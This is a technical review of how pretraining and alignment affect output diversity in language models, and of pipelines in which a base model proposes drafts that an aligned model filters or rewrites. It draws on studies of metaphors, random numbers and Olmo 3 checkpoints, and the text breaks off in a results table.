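# Base models as sources of variety in pipelines with aligned models

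## Base models, aligned models and pipelines that use both

A base model is a large language model that has only been pretrained, which means trained to continue text. An aligned model is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Most people use chatbots that run on aligned models. If an aligned model is given the same open-ended request fifty times, its answers tend to be similar. The base model it was made from gives more varied answers, but also a fair amount of nonsense. Some researchers have tried to keep the variety and remove the nonsense by having a base model produce many candidate answers and an aligned model discard or rewrite the bad ones.

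### What pretraining produces

Pretraining needs little more than documents. Software cuts each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the opening of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, trained its Olmo 3 base model this way on 6 trillion tokens. It then added 100 billion more in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller and more selective mix (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*).

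Because the model works one token at a time, the probability it gives to a whole answer $y$ after a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the answer before it.

This objective rewards accurate frequencies, regardless of whether the text is good. If a given opening could have come from a travel magazine, a forum regular or a spam page, the best predictor spreads its probability over the likely continuations from each, in proportion to how often each turns up. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained model to an author who must keep track of the psychology of many characters. Continuing a speech by Barack Obama takes some model of Obama, and continuing a forum thread takes some model of the people arguing in it. Drawing a text from a base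 model therefore roughly amounts to drawing an author and then something that author might write. This makes the texts varied, but it also causes much of the trouble, since plenty of authors are wrong, rude or off topic.

### Getting a base model to do a task

A base model that receives the bare line "Suggest a summer trip in the US" may well continue with a second question, as if the line came from a worksheet. The usual way round this is to write the beginning of a document whose natural continuation is the answer. For the summer trip, it could look like this:

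```
Forty summer trips in the United States, chosen by our readers

1. Canoeing and camping in the Boundary Waters, Minnesota. Go in
   late August, when there are fewer mosquitoes.
2. The Outer Banks of North Carolina by bicycle and ferry. Allow
   five days and book the campsites early.
3.
```

The model writes entry 3 and can continue past it to entries 4 and 5, so a program cuts the text where entry 3 ends, saves the entry, and runs the same prompt again to get another. A prompt like this is called "few-shot" because it contains a few examples, here the two finished entries. They set the length, format and tone without any instruction.

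Other openings work too. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked base models for metaphors in three ways: with a plain opening such as "Here is a metaphor about time", with three familiar metaphors before the unfinished one, and with the plain opening after "Sure! Happy to help." An older method is to imitate a whole chat. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 prompt by Askell and others that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The choice of opening matters for a pipeline because a prompt that specifies more about the writer leaves less room for variety.

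### What alignment adds

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model on them, still by next-token prediction, in a fixed format that marks where the request ends and the answer begins. The model then answers requests that it might previously have continued. The SFT data has far fewer authors than the web. Ai2 used about 2.3 million examples for the "Think" version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Karouzos and colleagues note that just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote all the reasoning in those examples. The "Instruct" version, for ordinary conversation, was trained on about 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources.

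Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model on these pairs, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Olmo 3 used roughly 200,000 pairs for Think and 260,000 for Instruct. Neither method, in its standard form, rewards an answer for differing from the other answers the model would have given.

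Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses a program instead of a human or model rater on tasks where a program can grade the answers. The model attempts maths problems with known results or coding tasks with tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Nobody supplies example answers, so this stage mostly changes the probabilities of outputs the model could already produce. Ai2 used about 105,000 prompts for this stage. It also released RL-Zero, a line of models trained this way directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO first.

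Some developers depart from this conventional order. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. According to the model card in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with SFT, then reinforcement learning, then distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs or probabilities of others.

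Marks and colleagues offer a reading that unifies all this. On their account, the model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even roughly right, it explains why someone would go back to the base model for ideas, since the other characters are easier to elicit there.

### Sampling and temperature

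Both kinds of model output probabilities, and a separate program draws a token from them, appends it and repeats. Temperature is a dial on that draw. At temperature $T$ the program replaces each probability $p_i$ by

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose there are only two possible destinations, Yellowstone with a probability of 0.8 and Maine with 0.2. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. Many set-ups also apply a "top-p" cut, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 0.95 and drops the rest.

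Raising an aligned model's temperature affects every token, including the many where only one continuation is grammatical or true. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a steep trade-off for any single model, in which the text gets worse as variety increases. Temperature also leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged, so if training has made a good continuation as unlikely as a typo, a higher temperature makes both more likely. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work by Verine and others for the claim that temperature cannot recover variety lost in training.

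Sampling temperatures differ between studies, which affects how to read their comparisons. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) sampled base models at 0.7 and each aligned model at the highest temperature that kept its output coherent, which was 1.0 for Llama and 1.2 for GPT-4o. Any lead in variety that its base models show is therefore despite their lower temperature. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6. The recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0, so the lower setting probably made its output less varied.

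### Two pipelines for one request

The summer trip is Wang and colleagues' own example of the problem. Over repeated tries, a base model may name many destinations, while the aligned model often names the same one. Both pipelines start with a program that runs the document-style prompt above, say, forty times, independently, and trims each result to a single entry.

In propose-then-filter, an aligned model then answers a few fixed questions about each draft separately. Is this a real place in the United States? Could an ordinary traveller do it in summer? Is it safe? The program drops the drafts that fail, removes duplicates, and passes on the rest word for word. Best-of-n is the extreme version, which keeps only one of n drafts, so any variety appears only across runs.

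In propose-then-rewrite, the aligned model receives each draft separately, with an instruction to keep the idea and fix the faults. It rejects none of them, so forty drafts produce forty finished suggestions. Zhu and colleagues built *BARE* on this design to produce training data. In *BARE*, the base model's prompt contains three examples, and the aligned model rewrites each draft once.

Four invented drafts show where the two part ways:

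| Draft from the base model | After a filter | After a refiner |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle the Green River through Labyrinth Canyon, Utah | Kept as it stands | Same trip, tidier wording |
| A week in Glacier National Park, Wyoming | Dropped: the park is in Montana | Same trip, right state |
| Swim in the pools above Vernal Fall, Yosemite | Dropped as dangerous | A walk up to the fall |
| Sign up to our newsletter for more great trips! | Dropped as off-task | A trip of the refiner's own choosing |

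A filter can discard a good idea over a small slip, as with Glacier, but it never adds anything to the text. A refiner can correct the slip and keep Glacier. The newsletter line contains no idea to preserve, so the refiner will probably replace it with the destination it would have suggested anyway. A rewritten set can therefore look complete even though some of its entries contain nothing from the base model.

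In both pipelines, only finished text passes from one model to the other, so the two need not share a vocabulary or a developer. Zhu and colleagues paired drafts from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B base model with rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The method of Wang and colleagues instead mixes two models inside one answer. A small routing rule picks which model supplies each token, so both models have to run side by side on the same half-written text.

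### The case in five premises

The argument for building such a pipeline rests on five claims, and it needs all of them.

1. **Base models vary more than aligned models on the same request.** This has to hold under the prompts a working pipeline would use, with their examples and fixed format, as well as under a loose opening line.
2. **Some of the extra variety is usable.** Forty drafts can differ because they name forty good trips, or because thirty of them have gone wrong in thirty ways. Karouzos and colleagues found that the share of lost variety that consisted of mere errors depends heavily on the task.
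3. **A filter or refiner keeps the usable part.** A judge that scores familiar answers highest would undo the base model's work, and so would a refiner that turns every draft into its own default.
4. **The second stage removes unsafe text.** A base model has had no safety training of the kind alignment provides, so the pipeline leans on whatever check comes after it.
5. **No simpler method does as well.** If forty drafts boil down to nine good trips, and one prompt asking an aligned model for twenty different trips yields fifteen, the pipeline has lost, and at a higher price.

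### Who can build one

The aligned model in a pipeline is easy to get, since paid access to any good chatbot is enough, but a strong base model is harder to get. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their strongest models in aligned form only. Base versions do exist inside such companies. For example, Marks and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's research blog, quote a story continuation from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova Forge service, announced in December 2025 (Amazon, 2025), lets customers add their own data early in the training of a Nova model. This gives them influence over training, rather than a base checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that anyone can download and sample from.

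Several developers of open-weight models publish base checkpoints, some of them very large. DeepSeek lists V4-Pro-Base, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller V4-Flash-Base on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. It released V4 on 24 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026). Mistral, based in Paris, says it released the base and instruct versions of Large 3.0 on 2 December 2025, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* lists the base weights as available on Hugging Face. The American company Arcee AI offers *Trinity-Large-Base*, a 398-billion-parameter model saved after 17 trillion tokens of pretraining and before any instruction tuning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) includes a one-trillion-parameter base model from July 2025.

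It is less clear whether the newest releases include base models. *Kimi K3* describes Moonshot AI's later model as having open "full model weights", which may or may not include the pretrained checkpoint. DeepSeek's September 2026 card for V4.1-Flash reports benchmark scores for a V4.1 base model but gives no download for it. The "Base model" field on a Hugging Face page can also mislead, because it names whatever model a file derives from. On AMAImedia's page for V4.1-Flash, that is the aligned release.

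Smaller base models are plentiful. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters (*Olmo 3*, 2025), and *Represented but misread* lists Qwen3 8B and Apertus 1.5 8B among the downloadable base models. For Apertus and the 7B Olmo models, the developers also released a checkpoint after each alignment stage, which is why so much of the research on lost variety uses Olmo. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B-Base* is smaller still. A model's size determines who can run it. Fortier and colleagues sampled their 7B and 8B models on a single A6000 graphics card, whereas V4-Pro-Base needs 1.6 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Few people seem to try running base models. DeepSeek's page showed 11,400 downloads for V4-Pro-Base when it showed 2.59 million for the aligned V4-Pro.

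A base model from 2026 may also have learned some assistant-like behavior in pretraining. Fortier and colleagues found that Qwen3's base model needed less prompting than the others to give repetitive, assistant-like answers, and suggested that its pretraining data may have contained more text written as instructions and replies.

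## How much more varied base models are, and how prompting narrows them

Good evidence supports the first premise, that base models vary more than aligned ones, when prompts are loose. The evidence is weaker for the tighter prompts that a working pipeline needs, because a base model can also repeat a few stock answers once the prompt makes clear what kind of answer is expected. The size of the gap also depends on the measure of variety, and common measures can rank the same two sets of outputs differently.

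### Four measures of variety

Take two invented sets of summer trips:

| Set A: one trip, four wordings | Set B: four trips, one wording |
|---|---|
| Go camping in Yellowstone | Go camping in Yellowstone |
| Pitch a tent at Yellowstone | Go sailing in Maine |
| Try Yellowstone under canvas | Go surfing in Oregon |
| Yellowstone, sleeping outdoors | Go climbing in Utah |

The measure that takes the least compute divides the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words) in a set by the total number of n-grams. Both sets contain 16 words. Set A has 13 different words and scores 0.81, while set B has 10 and scores 0.63, so set A scores higher even though it contains one idea and set B contains four. Counting two-word runs is no better here, since both sets then score 1.

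Random wording can raise this score without adding new ideas. Four identical copies of "Go camping in Yellowstone" score 0.25. If each copy ends in a different stray word, the score rises to 0.40, though the advice is the same. Base models produce stray words, so this score alone can overstate their variety.

Mean pairwise embedding distance gets closer to meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector $v_i$, and answers with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their similarity, and the measure is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs:

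$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Suppose every pair in set A has a similarity of 0.9 and every pair in set B has 0.3. The distances are then 0.1 and 0.7, so B, the more varied set, correctly has the larger distance.

One can also group the answers by meaning and count the groups. Set A has one and set B has four. The count is easy to read, but someone has to decide whether camping in Yellowstone and fishing in Yellowstone are one trip or two.

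The Vendi score, introduced by Friedman and Dieng, avoids that decision. It starts from the table of all pairwise similarities, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides every entry by the number of answers. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this table add up to 1, and the score is

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score can be read as the effective number of different answers. It equals 1 if all the answers are identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common. With the similarities above, set A has one eigenvalue of 0.925 and three of 0.025, giving a score of 1.4. Set B has one of 0.475 and three of 0.175, giving a score of 3.6.

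| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Meaning clusters | 1 | 4 |
| Vendi score | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The measures agree better on real answers than on contrived ones, though far from perfectly. Fortier and colleagues compared word-based measures with embedding similarity on 100 open-ended prompts and four families of checkpoints. The single-word measure tracked embedding similarity fairly well, with median rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.78. The correlations were only 0.33 to 0.59 for two-word runs and 0.19 to 0.40 for Self-BLEU, which compares longer phrases across answers. None of these measures reflects quality, so four unrelated pieces of nonsense would score very well on all of them.

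### The gap under loose prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic measurement in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT alone and then with RLHF on top. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each version at a temperature of 1. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike than the SFT summaries, in both n-grams and embeddings. A third measure, which counts how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. That is perhaps to be expected, since good summaries of one post should not contradict each other.

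Both models in the comparison were aligned, so it shows that RLHF narrows a model further after SFT. People sometimes miscite it as a result about base models. The effect also did not appear in some initial trials on general instruction-following, and Kirk and colleagues suspected this was because their measures were designed for short texts.

The team also tried using the reward model only for selection, keeping the best of 16 SFT summaries. When they collected one summary each from many different posts, the best-of-16 set was at least as varied as the plain SFT set in words and embeddings, while the RLHF set was somewhat less varied. At least on that test, selecting with the reward model avoided the narrowing caused by training on it.

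*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) directly compares the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to four aligned versions of each. One is Meta's Instruct model. The other three come from Tulu 3, an open alignment recipe: one with SFT, one with DPO, and one with the full recipe, including reinforcement learning.

Their simplest task was to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10. Every number in that range is valid and should be equally likely, so extra variety here cannot come from mistakes. Across 1,500 valid answers per model, the aligned models' answers were further from uniform than the base models' by a factor of roughly ten or more, on a chi-squared measure. Llama-Instruct answered "7" most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin.

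West and Potts raised the temperature of the 8B aligned models, to as high as 3.0, until the next token was at least as uncertain as in the base model. The aligned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, and much of the probability that the higher temperature shifted went to outputs that were not valid numbers.

They then had the models play two games against a program with access to their move probabilities. In rock paper scissors, the program always countered the model's most probable move. In hide and seek, it searched the most probable hiding place. The scores below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The last column shows a variant of the number task in which the model writes ten random numbers in a row.

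| 70B model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek | Unevenness of number sequences (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 | 29.2 |
| Tulu, SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 | 22.9 |
| Tulu, full | −33.6 | −33.6 | 18.3 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 | 43.6 |
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 | |

The base model lost least at rock paper scissors and won clearly at hide and seek. The 8B models show the same pattern in both games. The SFT version usually came second, which fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that later training stages reduce variety further.

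The number sequences are the exception. At 70B, all three Tulu models spread their numbers more evenly than the base model because they rarely repeated one. Ten truly random draws from 0 to 10 most often contain three repeats, as the base models' sequences did, while the aligned models' sequences most often contained none. The aligned models therefore failed to imitate random draws, but avoiding repeats is what someone who wants ten different summer trips needs. This is a reason to consider single-prompt lists from an aligned model as a serious alternative to these pipelines.

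The last task was closer to what people want variety for. The 70B base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model each wrote five four-line poems on each of four everyday topics. Crowdworkers compared the poems in pairs, with separate rounds for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the winning poem for originality on all four topics, never won for pleasantness, and won once for overall preference. The published poems about sleep are a fair example of the difference. The base model's five poems all begin differently, one with "Sleep is a temporary death," while all five of Llama-Instruct's begin with "Softly".

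The study covers only four topics and one family of models. Its prompts were also loose, with a short instruction, sometimes reworded to suit a base model, and no example answers. The results are therefore strong evidence that Llama 3.1's base models are more varied when given loose prompts, but the study did not test them with the examples and fixed format of a pipeline.

### Why alignment narrows a model

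The loss of variety depends partly on who writes the SFT data. A model that learns to write like just two teachers, as Olmo 3 Think did, will lose some of its ability to write like other authors. Karouzos and colleagues found that Think lost more variety at SFT, while Instruct, with its broader SFT data, lost more at DPO.

The same group found a related trade-off in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026). They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to summarise news articles, one on the dataset's reference summaries and the other on summaries by a larger teacher model. A judge model preferred the first version's output to the reference summary 55% of the time, and the second version's 83% of the time. Across their experiments, training on teacher-written answers generally improved results in the new domain but caused mode collapse, which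 a developer looking only at win rates would miss.

The people and models that rate answers add pressure toward familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias", human annotators' systematic preference for familiar over novel text. Model judges seem to share it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and others in which judges favored text they found easy to predict, regardless of who had written it. West and Potts' results for poems fit this pattern, with overall preference having a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Preference tuning on ratings like these would reward pleasantness but not originality.

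Even with unbiased raters, the usual training objective can squeeze out variety. In RLHF the developer typically maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage, called the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what model would result if training solved this problem perfectly. Its probabilities are

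$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes them add up to 1. For any two answers, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to suggest Yellowstone and a canoe trip, and the reward model scores Yellowstone 0.1 higher, maybe only because it is more familiar. At $\beta = 0.1$, the perfectly trained model suggests Yellowstone 2.7 times as often as the canoe trip. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the ratio is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$ to 1.

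Equal rewards preserve the imbalance between common and rare answers. A program that grades maths gives every correct answer a 1, so the exponential term is 1 and the ratio stays the same. If one correct method was 80 times as likely as another before training, it is still 80 times as likely afterwards, whatever the value of $\beta$. This kind of training removes wrong answers, but it also keeps any narrowing that SFT has already caused, because the reference model is usually the SFT model.

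To make the two methods equally likely, the rare one needs an extra reward of $\beta \ln 80$, which is only about 0.004 at $\beta = 0.001$. GX-Chen and colleagues built a training method on this idea, so the collapse looks like an avoidable consequence of the standard objective.

All this describes the end point of perfect training, which real runs do not reach. Researchers also disagree somewhat about the role of the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to reward maximisation itself and argues that the KL penalty limits this effect but needs careful tuning. On either account, a heavier penalty should preserve more of the reference model's variety. When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty for their summariser, its summaries of a given post became less varied, so the theory does not fully explain at least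 one real training run.

### The objection that base models converge too

Fortier and colleagues think the narrowing starts before alignment. On their account, a base model has already learned to favor a few answers to many open-ended requests, and alignment mostly brings them out. One of them, Peter West, had already helped document the gap between base and aligned models in the randomness study.

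The researchers first sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from the aligned checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3. The mean similarity between answers to the same question was already 0.71 to 0.81 after SFT alone, and 0.81 to 0.84 in the finished models. Nearly the same questions had the most uniform answers at both stages. The paper describes the increase after SFT as modest, which is fair for Olmo 3, but in the two Tulu models DPO added about 0.09, most of the increase between SFT and the finished model.

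This leaves open whether SFT created the sameness or revealed sameness that was already there, so they tested base models directly. Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B each completed 100 metaphors on each of five topics, with the plain, few-shot and assistant-style ("Sure! Happy to help.") prompts. With the plain prompt, Llama compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. With the few-shot prompt's familiar examples or the assistant-style prompt, its metaphors for time fell into two tight groups, rivers and thieves.

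The assistant-style opening gave the most uniform answers overall. The most common image for each topic, and its share of the completions, was:

| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| Olmo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
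| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

The narrowing came from four extra words at the start of the prompt, without any preference tuning or SFT. Base models from different developers even used the same images for doubt and language.

The third line of evidence comes from planting metaphors in SFT data. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors about unrelated topics, which taught it the format "[topic] is a [vehicle]" but nothing about time or hope. This alone brought out a favorite image for most of the five topics. Then they added one metaphor per topic and trained again. The added image made up 48% to 92% of the new model's answers when it was already the most common one, but 1% to 12% when it had been the sixth most common.

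Finally, they added deliberately odd food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich and language as a potluck. The model did not adopt them. Even when asked about time with the exact wording from training, it still wrote about a river in 48% of its responses. Their main runs trained only a small set of added parameters, but training the whole model gave the same pattern. One river example raised the share of responses using "river" from 57% to 90%, and the sandwich never appeared.

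The authors conclude from this that SFT can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. *The One-Word Census* (2026) cites other research, on random-generation tasks, that fits the first half of this conclusion. In that work, SFT "nucleates" onto a distribution already present in the base model, and preference tuning then settles within it.

The second half of the claim goes further than the paper's data. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor in the training set, under 1% of a small dataset, were enough for the model to learn it. Commercial SFT sets have millions of examples, often from a handful of teacher models that may well repeat their favorite phrases far more than seven times. Alignment also seems to change which phrase a model favors. For nostalgia, Llama's base model most often wrote "time machine" after the assistant-style opening, while the fine-tuned version most often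 wrote "photograph". The paper notes such switches and suggests that a base model has several candidate favorites, and that the prompt or the SFT data determines which one appears.

The 87% for "river" as an image of time is the most extreme number in the table. For the other topics, the top image appears in about a third of the completions on average. Some of the remaining images will be closely related, as with light, candle and lighthouse for hope, but the collapse is much milder than it is for time.

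The paper acknowledges that it covers only one task and five topics, and that its SFT experiments used a single base model and a far smaller dataset than real alignment does. It also did not analyse the pretraining data beyond a preliminary check, which found that how often a phrase occurs there does not by itself predict which images the models use most. Metaphors may be an unusually bad case, since English has a stock comparison for time but no stock summer trip. Still, it is hard to dismiss the central observation that a small change of prompt made three base models a good deal more repetitive, with no change to their weights.

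### What a usable prompt costs

In a pipeline, this creates a trade-off between variety and consistent formatting. The plain opening gave the most varied metaphors, but many did not follow the "[topic] is a [vehicle]" format. The researchers' extraction program sometimes failed to identify the image, so some of the apparent variety under that prompt may be parsing errors. Adding examples to the prompt fixes the format, but if the examples are clichés, the most likely next line is another cliché.

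The choice of examples makes a large difference. Fortier and colleagues varied how conventional the three sample metaphors were and counted the images for time:

| Images in the three examples | River | Thief | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollercoaster, drug, storm (common) | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Library, garden, kettle (less usual) | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| Journey, garden, microwave (mixed) | 64% | 15% | 21% |

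The less common examples had the same format as the common ones, and their "anything else" column held 26 different images. So a prompt can fix the format without making the content repetitive, if someone chooses the examples carefully. Just one familiar metaphor among the three examples brought back much of the repetition.

The completions picked up the theme of the examples, though the specific images did not dominate. When the sample metaphors came from nature, the completions drifted towards mist, seeds and fog. An easy precaution would be to draw different examples for each call, so that the drafts do not all drift in the same direction. Fortier and colleagues kept their examples fixed within each condition, so we can only guess how much this would help.

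For the summer trips, a page headed "chosen by our readers" that lists two well-known destinations is probably a poor prompt. A plainer title with two obscure trips should produce more varied drafts, but also more that are impractical or wrong.

Sampling settings matter less than examples, but they are easy to change. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the most common image accounted for 39% of answers on average at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Removing the top-p cutoff lowered that to 30%, and raising the temperature to 1.2 while keeping top-p at 0.9 lowered it to 28%. Tightening top-p to 0.7 raised it to 48%.

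The premise requires only that base models stay more varied than aligned ones under the same kind of prompt, but the metaphor experiments give little support for this. With the assistant-style opening, the most common image appeared in 44% of the Llama base model's completions on average, slightly more than in those of the version with light SFT. A pipeline that makes its base model sound like an assistant may therefore lose most of the variety the base model was meant to add. Few-shot examples need not reduce variety that much, since the few-shot drafts in *BARE* were still less alike than an aligned model's.

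### Instruction-like text in newer base models

Developers now often include question-and-answer text and other instruction-like material in pretraining or mid-training. A base model trained on millions of assistant replies could write like an assistant even when prompted with a plain opening. The published comparisons might therefore overstate how varied current base models are, since West and Potts tested only Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

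Fortier and colleagues offer only thin evidence on how instruction-like data affects a base model's variety. Qwen3, the model they suspected of having read more of it, was the quickest to turn repetitive but did not end up any narrower than the others. After the assistant-style opening, its top image accounted for 41% of completions on average, against 44% for Llama 3.1 and 46% for Olmo 3. If instruction-like data is the cause, it may make the assistant easier to trigger without removing the other voices. A prompt that clearly belongs to another kind of document should then still produce them.

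Comparing three models that differ in their data, size of training run and developer cannot settle this. A cleaner test would give identical prompts to checkpoints of one model before and after mid-training, or to two copies whose training data differs only in the instruction-like text. Someone choosing a base model for a pipeline can get a rough answer with much less work by sampling a hundred completions from each candidate with the real prompt and counting the distinct ideas.

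## How much of the extra variety is usable

Suppose a base model answers a request ten times, all ten answers differ, and seven are wrong. This set scores highly on the usual measures of variety, but only three of its answers are usable. The second premise, that some of the extra variety is usable, holds in most published tests. However, the amount varies widely by task, and an aligned model often supplies more usable variety from the same number of draws.

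### Counting only good answers

Effective semantic diversity is the variety in meaning that remains when only answers of acceptable quality count. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, define it in its simplest form as

$$E = \frac{\text{number of different meanings among the valid answers}}{\text{number of answers drawn}}$$

Here is an invented count for the summer trips, with ten draws from each model:

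| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 3 | 10 |
| Different trips among the good answers | 3 | 4 |
| Different trips per draw (E) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Different trips per good answer | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The aligned model produces more usable variety per draw, but the base model produces more per good answer. Variety per draw matters more for someone who uses every answer as it comes. A pipeline discards or repairs bad drafts, so variety per good answer matters more there, as long as the wasted drafts take little compute.

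E also falls as the number of draws grows, because any model eventually repeats itself. When the sets differ in size, Shypula and colleagues therefore compare answers in pairs. For stories, where exact repeats are rare, a pair scores

$$d(a, b) = V(a) \, V(b) \, (1 - \text{Sim}(a, b))$$

where $V$ is quality and $\text{Sim}$ is similarity, both from 0 to 1. Two completely different stories of quality 0.5 score 0.25. Two excellent stories that are half alike score 0.5. The formula is therefore hard on a model whose output is varied but mediocre.

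### Lost errors and lost ideas in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the errors that alignment removes from the good answers it removes. They used 13 checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3 model: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. They tested each checkpoint on 15 tasks, including maths, code, summaries, stories and contested questions. Each checkpoint answered 164 to 817 prompts per task, 16 times per prompt.

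The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance:

| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | only stage | 93% |

Ai2 started Instruct's SFT stage from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62%. Instruct's SFT loss is smaller because the model recovered some of that when trained on answers from more sources.

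RL-Zero kept its variety, but mostly while staying close to the base model in quality. Its six versions got 50% to 61% of the school maths problems in GSM8K right on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model picked RL-Zero's stories over the base model's only about half the time.

The base model's average distance was 0.37 at its recommended settings and 0.32 at the study's temperature of 0.6, so the table probably understates the loss somewhat.

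For six tasks with answers that a program can check, the researchers also measured the distance among correct answers only. If alignment had removed nothing but mistakes, an aligned model's correct answers would be as varied as the base model's correct answers. The last column divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers, using the published distances for the base model and the final Instruct model:

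| Task | Base: all / correct | Instruct: all / correct | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (format instructions) | 0.349 / 0.333 | 0.154 / 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 / 0.119 | 0.057 / 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 / 0.135 | 0.078 / 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 / 0.196 | 0.069 / 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 / 0.145 | 0.101 / 0.087 | 60% |
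| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 / 0.123 | 0.093 / 0.091 | 10% |

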